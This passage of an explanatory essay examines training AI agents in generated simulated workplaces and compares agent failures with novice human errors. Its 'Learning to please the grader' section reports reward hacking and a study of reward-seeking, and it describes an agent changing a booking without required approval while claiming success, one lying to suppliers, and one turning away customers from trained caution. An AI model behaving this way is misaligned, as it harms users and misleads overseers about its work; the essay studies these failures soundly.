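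When the code failed to run, the software sent the error message back to GPT-5 for another try. Code that runs can still be wrong. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the workplaces, found bugs in 74 of them and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. An agent that does everything right on such a task still fails, so training may discourage the right actions.

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) builds its tasks around real files. Its software searches the public web for documents that suit a given occupation. The model GLM-5.2 then writes a request, any other files the job needs and a scoring list of about 42 items. One task is to review a retrofitted guard on a roll-forming machine, which shapes sheet metal. An agent attempts each task, and for every item it misses, GLM-5.2 decides whether the fault lies in the agent's work, the task or the scoring list. The software repairs faulty tasks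 and lists, and discards any that still have the same fault after three rounds. This catches contradictions such as a request that refers to a missing file. But GLM-5.2 fills every role, as Gemini did in ResidencyRL, so it can overlook its own errors when it checks the tasks and lists it wrote.

### Code or a language model

Ordinary code runs the workplaces in AgentMercury and Agent World Model. If an agent books the last hotel room, the database records it, and the next search finds no rooms. A language model can simulate the software instead. It receives the hotel's rules, a list of tools and the opening state, and makes up a response whenever the agent uses a tool. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test agents in 100 professional scenarios, including nuclear safety alerts and wildfire evacuations, which existing tests did not cover. However, the model has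 to keep track of the hotel itself and may sell the same room twice.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods by training models of three sizes on the same tasks and tools, with either code or GPT-5 running the workplace. They then tested the models on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Practice with code raised the success rate at every size, while practice with GPT-5 lowered it at two of the three. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, scored 36.7% before practice, 39.0% after practice with code and 31.4% after practice with GPT-5.

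Simulating a workplace with a language model can succeed when done more carefully. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate both the tools and the user, and showed it the earlier tool calls on the same task to keep its responses consistent. After practising on these tasks and some maths and search problems, their agent more than doubled its average score on τ²-Bench.

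Developers also need to choose the right model to simulate the software, since a good agent isn't necessarily a good simulator. When Hu and colleagues tried models in both roles, GPT-5.2 was the best agent and the worst simulator.

### New tasks and new kinds of work

Jeong and Yoon trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models by reinforcement learning. The smaller one practised on 3,200 tasks from 2,313 companies, with eight attempts at each task. They compared both models with their untrained versions on other researchers' tests. One test, *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, contains 1,150 tasks that experts prepared in eight areas of office work. Its checkers examine the final records.

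| Test | 4 billion weights: before | After | 35 billion weights: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 12.3 | 15.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| Airline customer service | 48.8 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.6 | 44.0 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 45.9 | 56.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

EnterpriseOps-Gym measures transfer to new tasks. The companies and task writers are new, but the work still consists of emails, calendars, staff records and support tickets. The gain of just over three points is larger than the variation between test runs, but it is modest, since the smaller model still fails about five tasks out of six.

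The gains on tests of other kinds of work are harder to explain. Updating customer records has little to do with competition maths, yet the smaller model improved three times as much at maths as at office tasks. Jeong and Yoon think the workplaces taught it general skills, such as keeping track of information and respecting constraints. A simpler explanation is that it learned to finish its answers. The training penalised repetition, and far fewer responses were cut off by the length limit as training went on. A model that finishes more of its solutions will score higher at maths even if it reasons no better. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with a model that had practised for as long on something else, rather than with an untrained one.

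Practice can also teach an agent the quirks of a particular setup. Wang and colleagues' model with 8 billion weights improved from 59.6% to 80.4% on a set of simple tool-use questions after training, but they had made the models reach every tool through a special interface. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, tested the same model in its own setup, where the trained and untrained versions both scored 90.2%. Most of the original gain may therefore have come from getting used to the interface. The model's improvement at customer service was similar in both sets of tests. Its score on τ²-Bench rose from 26% to 33% in Wang and colleagues' tests and from 26% to 34% in Dong and colleagues'.

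Some skills are brittle. Jeong and Yoon also trained the larger Qwen model to design new companies, using records of how their own software had built them. It produced a valid design for 25 of 30 business descriptions, up from one before training. Adding a recipe and a worked example to the task raised the untrained model's score from one to six, but lowered the trained model's from 25 to three.

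WorkGenesis comes closest to the work of experienced professionals, but its agent learned by imitating another model. Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on records of GLM-5.2 doing 20,000 tasks from 65 occupations. On GDPval, a test that compares finished pieces of professional work, the model's rating rose from 1053 to 1352. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about 85% of comparisons with the original model. On tasks from bankers, consultants and lawyers, its success rate rose from 13.4% to 25.2%.

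These are large gains, but the agent still trailed GLM-5.2, which scored 1510 and 29.7%. Copying a stronger model might have helped with tasks from almost any source. The training also covered so many occupations that the tests probably contained more new tasks than new professions.

AgentMercury's agents practise only short jobs, with at most 20 rounds of tool use. They don't practise remembering in June what they ordered in April, a skill the café's agent badly needed.

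### How much variety is enough

Training in too few workplaces can make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model in only ten, its test scores fell sharply. Training in 100 workplaces gave much better results, and training in 526 gave better results still. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their model averaged 18.4% on four tests before training and 38.5% after training in 1,978 workplaces, with smaller gains after the first 500. They also trained their models to imitate 40,000 records of a stronger model at work, which contributed to the improvement.

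The companies are less varied than their number suggests. In AgentMercury, every company has the same ten tools for staff records, email and chat, plus up to four other kinds of record that agents can search, list, read and update. When Jeong and Yoon compared the wording of the tasks, 8.3% had a near-duplicate, usually at a different company. If a van-leasing firm and a dental practice use the same services, their tasks may differ in little more than the names.

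### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Even a varied collection teaches little if the tasks have the wrong difficulty. Group-based reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same task, gives each attempt a number called its advantage. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group.

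Suppose the agent succeeds in two attempts out of eight, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The training program adjusts the model roughly in proportion to these advantages.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
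|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. But if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent then learns nothing from the task, although the attempts still take time and money.

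If an agent has a 1% chance of passing a task, 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain only failures. If it has a 50% chance, fewer than 1% of groups will be all successes or all failures. Many generated tasks are so hard that they rarely produce a mix of the two. Each of Wang and colleagues' three models failed every attempt at about a quarter of its training tasks.

Jeong and Yoon discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Partial credit makes such groups less common, since an agent that passes three checks out of five earns more than one that passes two. Jeong and Yoon also skip the division by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate small differences. If seven attempts score 0.80 and one scores 0.82, the division gives the slightly better attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures would get. Without it, the advantage is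 only +0.0175.

### Raising the difficulty

As an agent improves, it learns less from tasks that have become routine, so developers can use a curriculum that supplies harder ones. Dong and colleagues make a task harder by requiring a longer chain of tool calls and by rewriting the request to remove hints about which tools to use. They keep a task only if a test agent solves it at least twice in five tries.

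Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong model, solved most of the tasks in only one of ten attempts. A weaker agent would fail many of these tasks every time and learn nothing from them. Training the agent to imitate a stronger model first probably helps, because it then succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

Dong and colleagues also use the agent's failures to choose what it practises next. After a round of training, the agent attempts new tasks in a sample of workplaces. Another model reviews its failures, identifies its weakest areas and writes guidelines for generating more tasks in those areas. Over two such rounds, the score of their model with 14 billion weights rose from 52.4% to 54.9% and then 55.8% on a general test of tool use, and from 29.5% to 36.3% and then 38.1% on a test of database work. Their text and table are inconsistent about a third test. A weaker model from another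 team also improved.

The second round helped less than the first, and some of the improvement would probably have come from extra training on any tasks. To find out how much the choice of tasks mattered, the researchers would need to give another copy of the model the same amount of practice on tasks picked at random.

Training in generated workplaces has so far helped least with the hardest tasks. On τ²-Bench, Wang and colleagues' middle-sized model gained about nine points on the simplest tasks and about half as much on the hardest.

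### Vague instructions

A task can also be hard because the instructions leave something out. The company Turing built Calendar Gym to test whether agents can schedule meetings when they can't see everything in other people's calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendar in ordinary words. Colleagues usually say something like "the sales team's calendar" and expect the other person to work out which one they mean, and an agent that practises only with identifiers doesn't learn to do this.

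Overly detailed instructions also weaken the learning signal. If the instructions are to check the logs, then the database, and then undo the last update, nearly every attempt will follow the same steps and earn the same reward, so the advantages will be close to zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore rewrote their tasks to hide important details. In one example, the agent learns only that a checkout service is failing again. It has to ask the simulated user to find out that a new version of the software has just gone live.

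They compared several ways of training a model with 8 billion weights. Its average success rate across the three parts of τ²-Bench was:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Maths and search problems only | 28.8% |
| Maths, search and fully specified workplace tasks | 28.7% |
| Maths, search and vague workplace tasks | 43.3% |

Adding the fully specified tasks to the maths and search problems did not improve the agent's score on τ²-Bench, but adding the vague ones raised it by almost 15 points. The vagueness itself may not explain the gain, because the vague tasks also gave the agent practice at questioning a user, which τ²-Bench requires and the fully specified tasks did not.

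Software can also return incomplete information. Hu and colleagues found that agents completed 67.5% of tasks when their tools worked perfectly, 62.6% when the tools sometimes returned an error message, and 53.4% when the tools sometimes left out data without warning. Training an agent only with reliable software gives it no practice at noticing such gaps.

### Learning to please the grader

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from a task of the right difficulty. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment where a model draws a pelican on a bicycle. The automatic checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes, so the model could earn a reward without learning to draw the bird. In a project to teach a model to paint, the grader gave a zero whenever its own software timed out, as though the painting were bad. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts from the group of attempts.

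Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward discouraged their middle-sized model from declining to use a tool. The reward penalized incorrectly formatted tool calls, and the tasks never required the agent to refuse. The model's score on tests of hallucination fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, while the other two models' scores hardly changed.

In each of these cases, the model could exploit a quirk of one grader. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what any grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later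 versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

That was one run of one model, and safety training might reduce the effect. But an agent like this would be a worrying shop manager, because it would do well at whatever it thought someone was checking. If it believed only the bank balance counted, it would have a reason to refuse refunds.

Varied training helps agents transfer what they learn, but it may also encourage them to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

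As a rough illustration, suppose an agent completes 10,000 successful attempts. If they all take place in one bakery, training can reinforce a local habit, such as ordering extra bread before a Monday holiday, thousands of times. Spread over 1,000 companies, the same number of attempts gives habits that suit only one company about ten successes each, while a habit that helps everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. Reading a company's rules before acting is a habit that helps everywhere, and so is looking for whatever the checker counts. Both raise the agent's score as long as the checker rewards good work, but when the checker is wrong, an agent that looks for what it counts will score higher.

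### Can better checkers help?

An agent should gain less from merely appearing to succeed when its checker is harder to fool. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a case in which a traveller with a $1,450 hotel booking wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room. Company rules require a manager to approve the swap first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. A grader that read only the conversation might have passed these attempts, but ThinkingBox checks the records the agent leaves behind.

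Kundu and Milletari then used these checks as the reward. After 50 training steps on other tasks, the agent left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. Of 507 test tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. This is a strict standard, since an agent with a 95% chance of passing each attempt would pass all 20 only about 36% of the time.

The choice of checker can even decide whether practice helps at all. Wang and colleagues trained models with a language model as the judge, with code that inspected the database, and with a judge that could also see what the code had found. The success rates on τ²-Bench were:

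| Checker used in training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.8% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Judge alone | 15.7% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Code alone | 14.9% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| Judge with the code's findings | 22.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

With only the judge or only the code, the largest model performed worse after practising than before. The code was sometimes wrong because of bugs in the workplace, and the judge alone couldn't detect whether the agent had changed the records.

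Checks of this kind work best where a rule settles the matter. A database can show whether a manager approved a change, but not whether dismissing an employee was wise. Experts' scoring lists might cover more of what judgement involves. ResidencyRL offers some support for detailed scoring, because physicians who compared the consultations usually preferred the agent trained on its scores. Zhu and colleagues' lists have not yet had such a test, because the team used them to repair tasks and never as a reward.

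Real outcomes would be harder to fake, but none of these projects used them as a reward. Such outcomes arrive slowly, depend partly on luck, and can still reward misconduct, just as lying to suppliers helped the agent in the vending simulation. A higher success rate also can't show that an agent has stopped trying to please its grader. To find out, researchers could train agents with different checkers and give them Højmark and colleagues' test, in which the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants.

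## Whether agents fail the way novices do

An agent that practises in generated companies can learn to read the rules and check its work. Whether that would have helped the café's agent or the simulated lender depends on why they failed. Beginners fail because they lack experience, so practice is the natural remedy. An agent may make the same mistake because it no longer has its record of an earlier order, and practice at ordering won't restore that record.

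The five novice errors drawn from firefighting, chess and physics are one standard for comparison. Studies of people who start businesses provide a second, which is closer to the work these agents have been doing.

### How experienced founders differ from beginners

*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared how 27 expert founders and 37 MBA students planned the launch of the same imaginary product, a game about starting a business. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers analysed the transcripts. The experts had each taken at least one company public and had founded 7.3 companies on average. The students had spent an average of 11 years in large organisations, but 87% had never started a business.

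Participants first had to say who might buy the game and how they would learn more about the market. They then received market research and had to choose which customers to pursue and how to reach them.

| What they did | Experts (of 27) | Students (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Said they did not believe the market research | 15 | 2 |
| Suggested customers that the materials had not mentioned | 12 | 2 |
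| Talked about the business as a whole | 21 | 4 |
| Worried about costs or the money available | 24 | 16 |

(A table in the same paper gives 14 and 3 for the first row.)

Most experts also rejected surveys and focus groups as ways to learn about the market. One founder, who wanted feedback from real customers instead of a forecast, said, "I'd just go try to sell it", even before starting production. About half the experts brought up possible partners, compared with a tenth of the students. Neither group talked much about gut feeling, which came up nine times among the experts and six among the students.

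Dew and colleagues call the experts' way of thinking effectual, meaning that a founder starts with the means at hand and risks only what the business can afford to lose. They compare the experts to a cook who looks at what is in the kitchen and imagines a meal, and the students to one who picks a recipe and then looks for the ingredients.

Experience may not be the cause of the striking difference between the groups. The experts were 27 years older on average, and the students were taking courses that teach people to rely on market research. Dew and colleagues themselves suspect that the MBA explains part of the result. In a reply, *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision making* (2009), Robert Baron objected that a single comparison of two such different groups can't establish what made them different. The experts had also all succeeded, so founders who ignored the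 market research and went bankrupt could not have been in the sample. Nobody tested whether the experts' plans would have made more money.

In *Opportunity Recognition as the Detection of Meaningful Patterns*, Baron and Ensley (2006) asked first-time and repeat founders open-ended questions about business opportunities they had pursued or rejected. The repeat founders had started an average of 2.6 businesses, so the bar for experience was much lower than in Dew and colleagues' study. The repeat founders' idea of a good opportunity was clearer and more detailed than the first-time founders', and had more to do with running a business, such as whether it would bring in cash. Baron (2006), in an article that appears to describe the same study, adds that beginners tended to be fascinated by novelty. The two groups were close in age, which makes age a less likely explanation for the differences.

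Founders may remember past decisions as more sensible than they were. In *Prototypical Dimensions of Business Opportunity in Early Stages of the Entrepreneurial Process*, Costa, Santos and Caetano (2013) raise this problem and avoid it by giving new scenarios to 90 students who had never started a business. The scenarios described a low-cost airline or a maker of gourmet crisps, and included details about customers' problems, cash flow or risk. The students gave weight to all three, and most to risk. So people with no experience can use the experts' criteria when they are given the relevant information, but they may lack the habit of raising these questions themselves.

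That habit is useful to look for in an agent. A language model is trained on thousands of textbooks that cover cash flow, so it usually answers questions about the subject well. Running a shop is harder because the agent has to consider cash flow without being asked about it.

### Eight failures

The table compares eight failures from the earlier cases with the errors novices make. The last column gives the most plausible explanation other than inexperience.

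| Failure | Matching novice error | What does not match | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office shop sold metal cubes at a loss | Acting before checking the cost | It could search for prices and had plenty of time | Missing tools, trained helpfulness |
| The office shop brought back discounts it had promised to abolish | None | It had just agreed that they made no sense | Trained helpfulness |
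| The café ordered canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Surface matching | People learn this by eating, before they ever work in a café | No experience of food |
| The café bought supplies it already had | Ignoring goods on order, as in the beer game | A person would see the boxes | Lost context |
| The boutique let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts | Missed cue | The agent had written the rule on lateness itself | Lost context, passivity |
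| GPT-5.4 let the simulated lender run out of cash | No early preparation | It had spotted the danger in the first month | Passivity, lost context |
| GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers in the market trial | Rule applied without regard to context | Little, since a nervous newcomer might do the same | Trained caution |
| The AI doctor, before its training, missed crucial questions | Missed cues | It usually picked the right disease when given the full case | Too little reward for asking |

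The AI doctor is the best example of an agent failing through inexperience, because practice, the obvious remedy, worked. Like medical students, the agent settled on a diagnosis too early. After practising on simulated patients, it missed far fewer critical questions, although its medical knowledge had hardly changed.

The lender's bankruptcy looks partly like inexperience. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B both trusted a forecast much as the MBA students did, and an experienced founder would probably have asked sooner how long the money would last. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, though, because they had no accounts that could have contradicted the market research.

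Claude Fable 5.2 overpaid for stock in the simulated vending business, which is another mistake a beginner might make. Nothing suggests that it had forgotten an earlier price or was trying to please its suppliers. A new shopkeeper who accepted a wholesaler's emailed quote without question would overpay in much the same way.

Novices are less likely than agents to forget their own orders. A café manager in their first week may order too many gloves, but then has to find somewhere to put them, and so is unlikely to buy more a few days later. An agent that has lost the record of its order has no such reminder.

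The mistakes with the discounts and the late employee don't look much like inexperience either, because both agents reached the right answer as soon as someone raised the subject. A beginner usually can't think of the right answer even after a prompt. The physics student who sorted problems by their wording had plenty of time to think about each one and still chose the wrong principle.

People also sometimes fail to act on what they know. A veteran fire officer went down to a restaurant basement without a hose crew, and many managers put off awkward conversations with employees. So an agent's failure to act doesn't prove that its problem is unique to machines. But it suggests that more practice at recognising the situation wouldn't help, since the agent can already recognise it.

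The agents often made basic mistakes despite showing advanced knowledge. GPT-5.4 began with an excellent analysis of the lender's finances, but later called the company healthy because it was reading the previous month's balance. People tend to learn to read a bank balance before they learn to analyse a lender's financing, so an employer can assume that a candidate who gives such an analysis also has many simpler skills. That assumption is unsafe with an agent, which may interview impressively and still forget to schedule staff for the shop's second day.

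Such a list probably makes agents look stranger than they are, because people seldom write about an agent's ordinary beginner's mistakes.

### Changing only the memory

An agent's resemblance to a novice is weak evidence of why it fails, because different causes can produce the same mistake. Changing one thing about the agent and seeing whether the failure goes away is more informative.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar environments, where it has to work out the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000.

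The model could learn nearly all the rules of a new environment, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. On its own, the first score might have suggested that the model was poor at learning rules, but most of its failures with notes alone seem to have come from losing track of its own reasoning.

The effect may not be the same size in a shop, because these environments are much shorter than a season of running a café, where even the best software has to discard some context. But the result makes lost context a serious explanation for failures in long jobs, and it is consistent with the boutique case, where a good handbook went unused. An agent's notes contain only what it thought worth writing down, so they may leave out the reason for a decision or what the agent expected to happen next.

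A researcher could adapt the physicists' sorting task to test situation recognition by writing pairs of business cases that look alike but need different responses. Two bakeries might both run out of bread by noon, one because a holiday is coming and the other because a delivery was late. Other pairs would look different but share a cause, such as a café that reorders gloves already on their way and a brewery that does the same with barley. An agent that grouped the cases by product or wording would be acting like a novice. The cases would have to be new, because a model may have been trained on the published physics problems and their answers. They should also fit easily in the context window, so that memory limits couldn't explain a bad result.

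### Experts and models on the same research problems

AI research offers a more direct comparison of experts and models. Researchers use "research taste" to mean judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement about experiments. They set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

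The researcher, either a person or a model, described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried it out for everyone, so programming skill didn't affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard for the models.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model working at that rate would reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but it is entirely above 1, the level at which the model would only match the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

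The models still made some mistakes that the experts avoided. The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Suppose that scores from identical experiments vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a researcher tries a new method that is no better than the old one. After one run of each, the new method will appear at least 0.5 points better about 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each lowers that to about 8%. A researcher who runs each method only once will regularly adopt useless changes. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it kept changing the price of its phone app with only a handful of users.

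Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically changed one thing at a time. It seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when the software broke. This looks like the novice error of acting without definite expectations, but it may have a simple remedy. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. That version often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. A fire commander did much the same when he gave the smoke at a plastics factory 30 to 60 seconds to turn white.

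The extra thinking made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient and raised the total cost by 53%. With so few problems, chance could account for the gain. The change in behaviour is still interesting, because the model could already form expectations without further training but had not been doing so.

Neither the experts nor the models came up with anything radically new. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was not already in the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a method structurally.

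### Judging ideas without a score

Models do much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in their judgements. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

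That is about 55 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and because Fable 5 was the best of several models, its lead over chance may be partly due to luck.

Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise would predict the contrast with TasteVal. In TasteVal, a model gets feedback on its latest idea within minutes, and developers can build many training tasks of that kind. It may take years to find out whether a safety proposal was any good, and nobody finds out if it isn't funded. Baig and colleagues describe evaluating research ideas as a task whose results are hard to verify. On this explanation, models acquire good judgement only where feedback is quick and clear, just as recruiters are poor at choosing staff because they lack such feedback.

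Another result from AI safety supports this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI models look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, that public tests can measure. The models' best methods significantly reduced all ten. So models can do useful work in the field that TASTE covers, at least when they can check their progress with a test.

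*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that propose research themselves. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The models took up the tasks and methods that researchers were using but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which were which thought that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short in their chances of success. A model can learn presentation from finished papers, but those papers include much less about the plans that researchers dropped because they would not have worked.

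### Why this does not settle the matter

TasteVal also differs from TASTE in measuring results rather than agreement with experts, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out. If safety researchers seldom learn which proposals would have succeeded, then by Kahneman and Klein's argument the researchers' confidence deserves little weight. Discussing the proposals together may have made them agree more without making them more accurate. TASTE can't show whether a model that disagrees with them has good or poor judgement. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

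Feedback may also have built good judgement during training, or it may make good judgement less necessary during the test. A researcher with mediocre ideas can do well in TasteVal by trying several and keeping whichever scores best, whereas TASTE allows only one choice.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depended on seeing a score by hiding the scoring method and intermediate results for four of the problems. Efficiency roughly halved for both models, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5, though with four problems neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and their efficiency might also have halved if the scores had been hidden. Opus 5.0 partly compensated by building its own test from public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test contained, which is a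 sensible thing for an experienced researcher to do.

The role of feedback in training is even less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models to choose experiments well, in which case the skill is a by-product of general improvement. That would not explain why general improvement hasn't also brought models up to the experts' level on TASTE. Feedback on other technical tasks may help models choose experiments but not compare proposals.

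Testing the explanation properly would mean supplying the missing feedback and seeing whether judgement improved. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) comes close. According to a summary of the paper, researchers trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers to tell which paper in each pair had received more citations, and it became a better judge than GPT-5.2. This shows that feedback can teach a model something about which research other scientists will value. But citations also reflect fashion and the fame of a paper's authors, so the model may have learned to predict popularity. Testing it on TASTE's 92 pairs would be informative, and following the proposals to find out which ones worked would be better still.

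### Matching the remedy to the failure

A shop owner can find out what went wrong most quickly by replaying the decision with one thing changed. Suppose an agent is about to order gloves it doesn't need. If it stops when the current stock appears on the order form, the problem was memory. If it orders sensibly only when someone asks how many gloves the café uses in a week, it had the necessary knowledge but didn't raise the question itself. If it still orders thousands even with both the stock figures and the question, it probably lacks judgement about quantities, and practice might help. Each version needs several repeats because the agent may decide differently each time. The question also has to be neutral, unlike the one Andon Labs asked its boutique agent about the late employee.

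An agent that loses context needs better memory, or software that displays the relevant facts when it makes a decision. Practice could still help indirectly by teaching the agent to count the boxes before it orders more. But it can learn that only in an environment where its own records disappear and forgetting them costs money. An agent that practises on twenty-step jobs, with everything still in its context window, has no reason to learn the habit.

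Missing tools are usually the cheapest problem to fix. The office shop's display of purchase prices is an example.

Correcting helpfulness that an agent learned in training takes different rewards, and more practice could make the problem worse. If simulated customers score an agent running a shop on how satisfied they are, it will learn that discounts raise its score. The reward has to account for what discounts cost the shop, and the simulation has to run long enough for the losses to show.

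Passivity also depends on what the score counts. In the market trial, GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, so an agent trained on 77-hour profits would learn to leave its money unspent. In the lender simulation, inaction leads to bankruptcy, but the score counts borrowed money as if the company had earned it. An agent trained on that score might learn to borrow too much, which could be a more expensive fault in a finance chief than passivity.

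Practice is the most promising remedy for the remaining failures: weak bargaining, late preparation, unasked questions and misread noise. Written instructions are still worth trying first, since a short written routine was enough for Gemini 3.5 Flash to keep the simulated lender in business in most runs. That routine came from practice, but another agent could use it without doing the practice runs.
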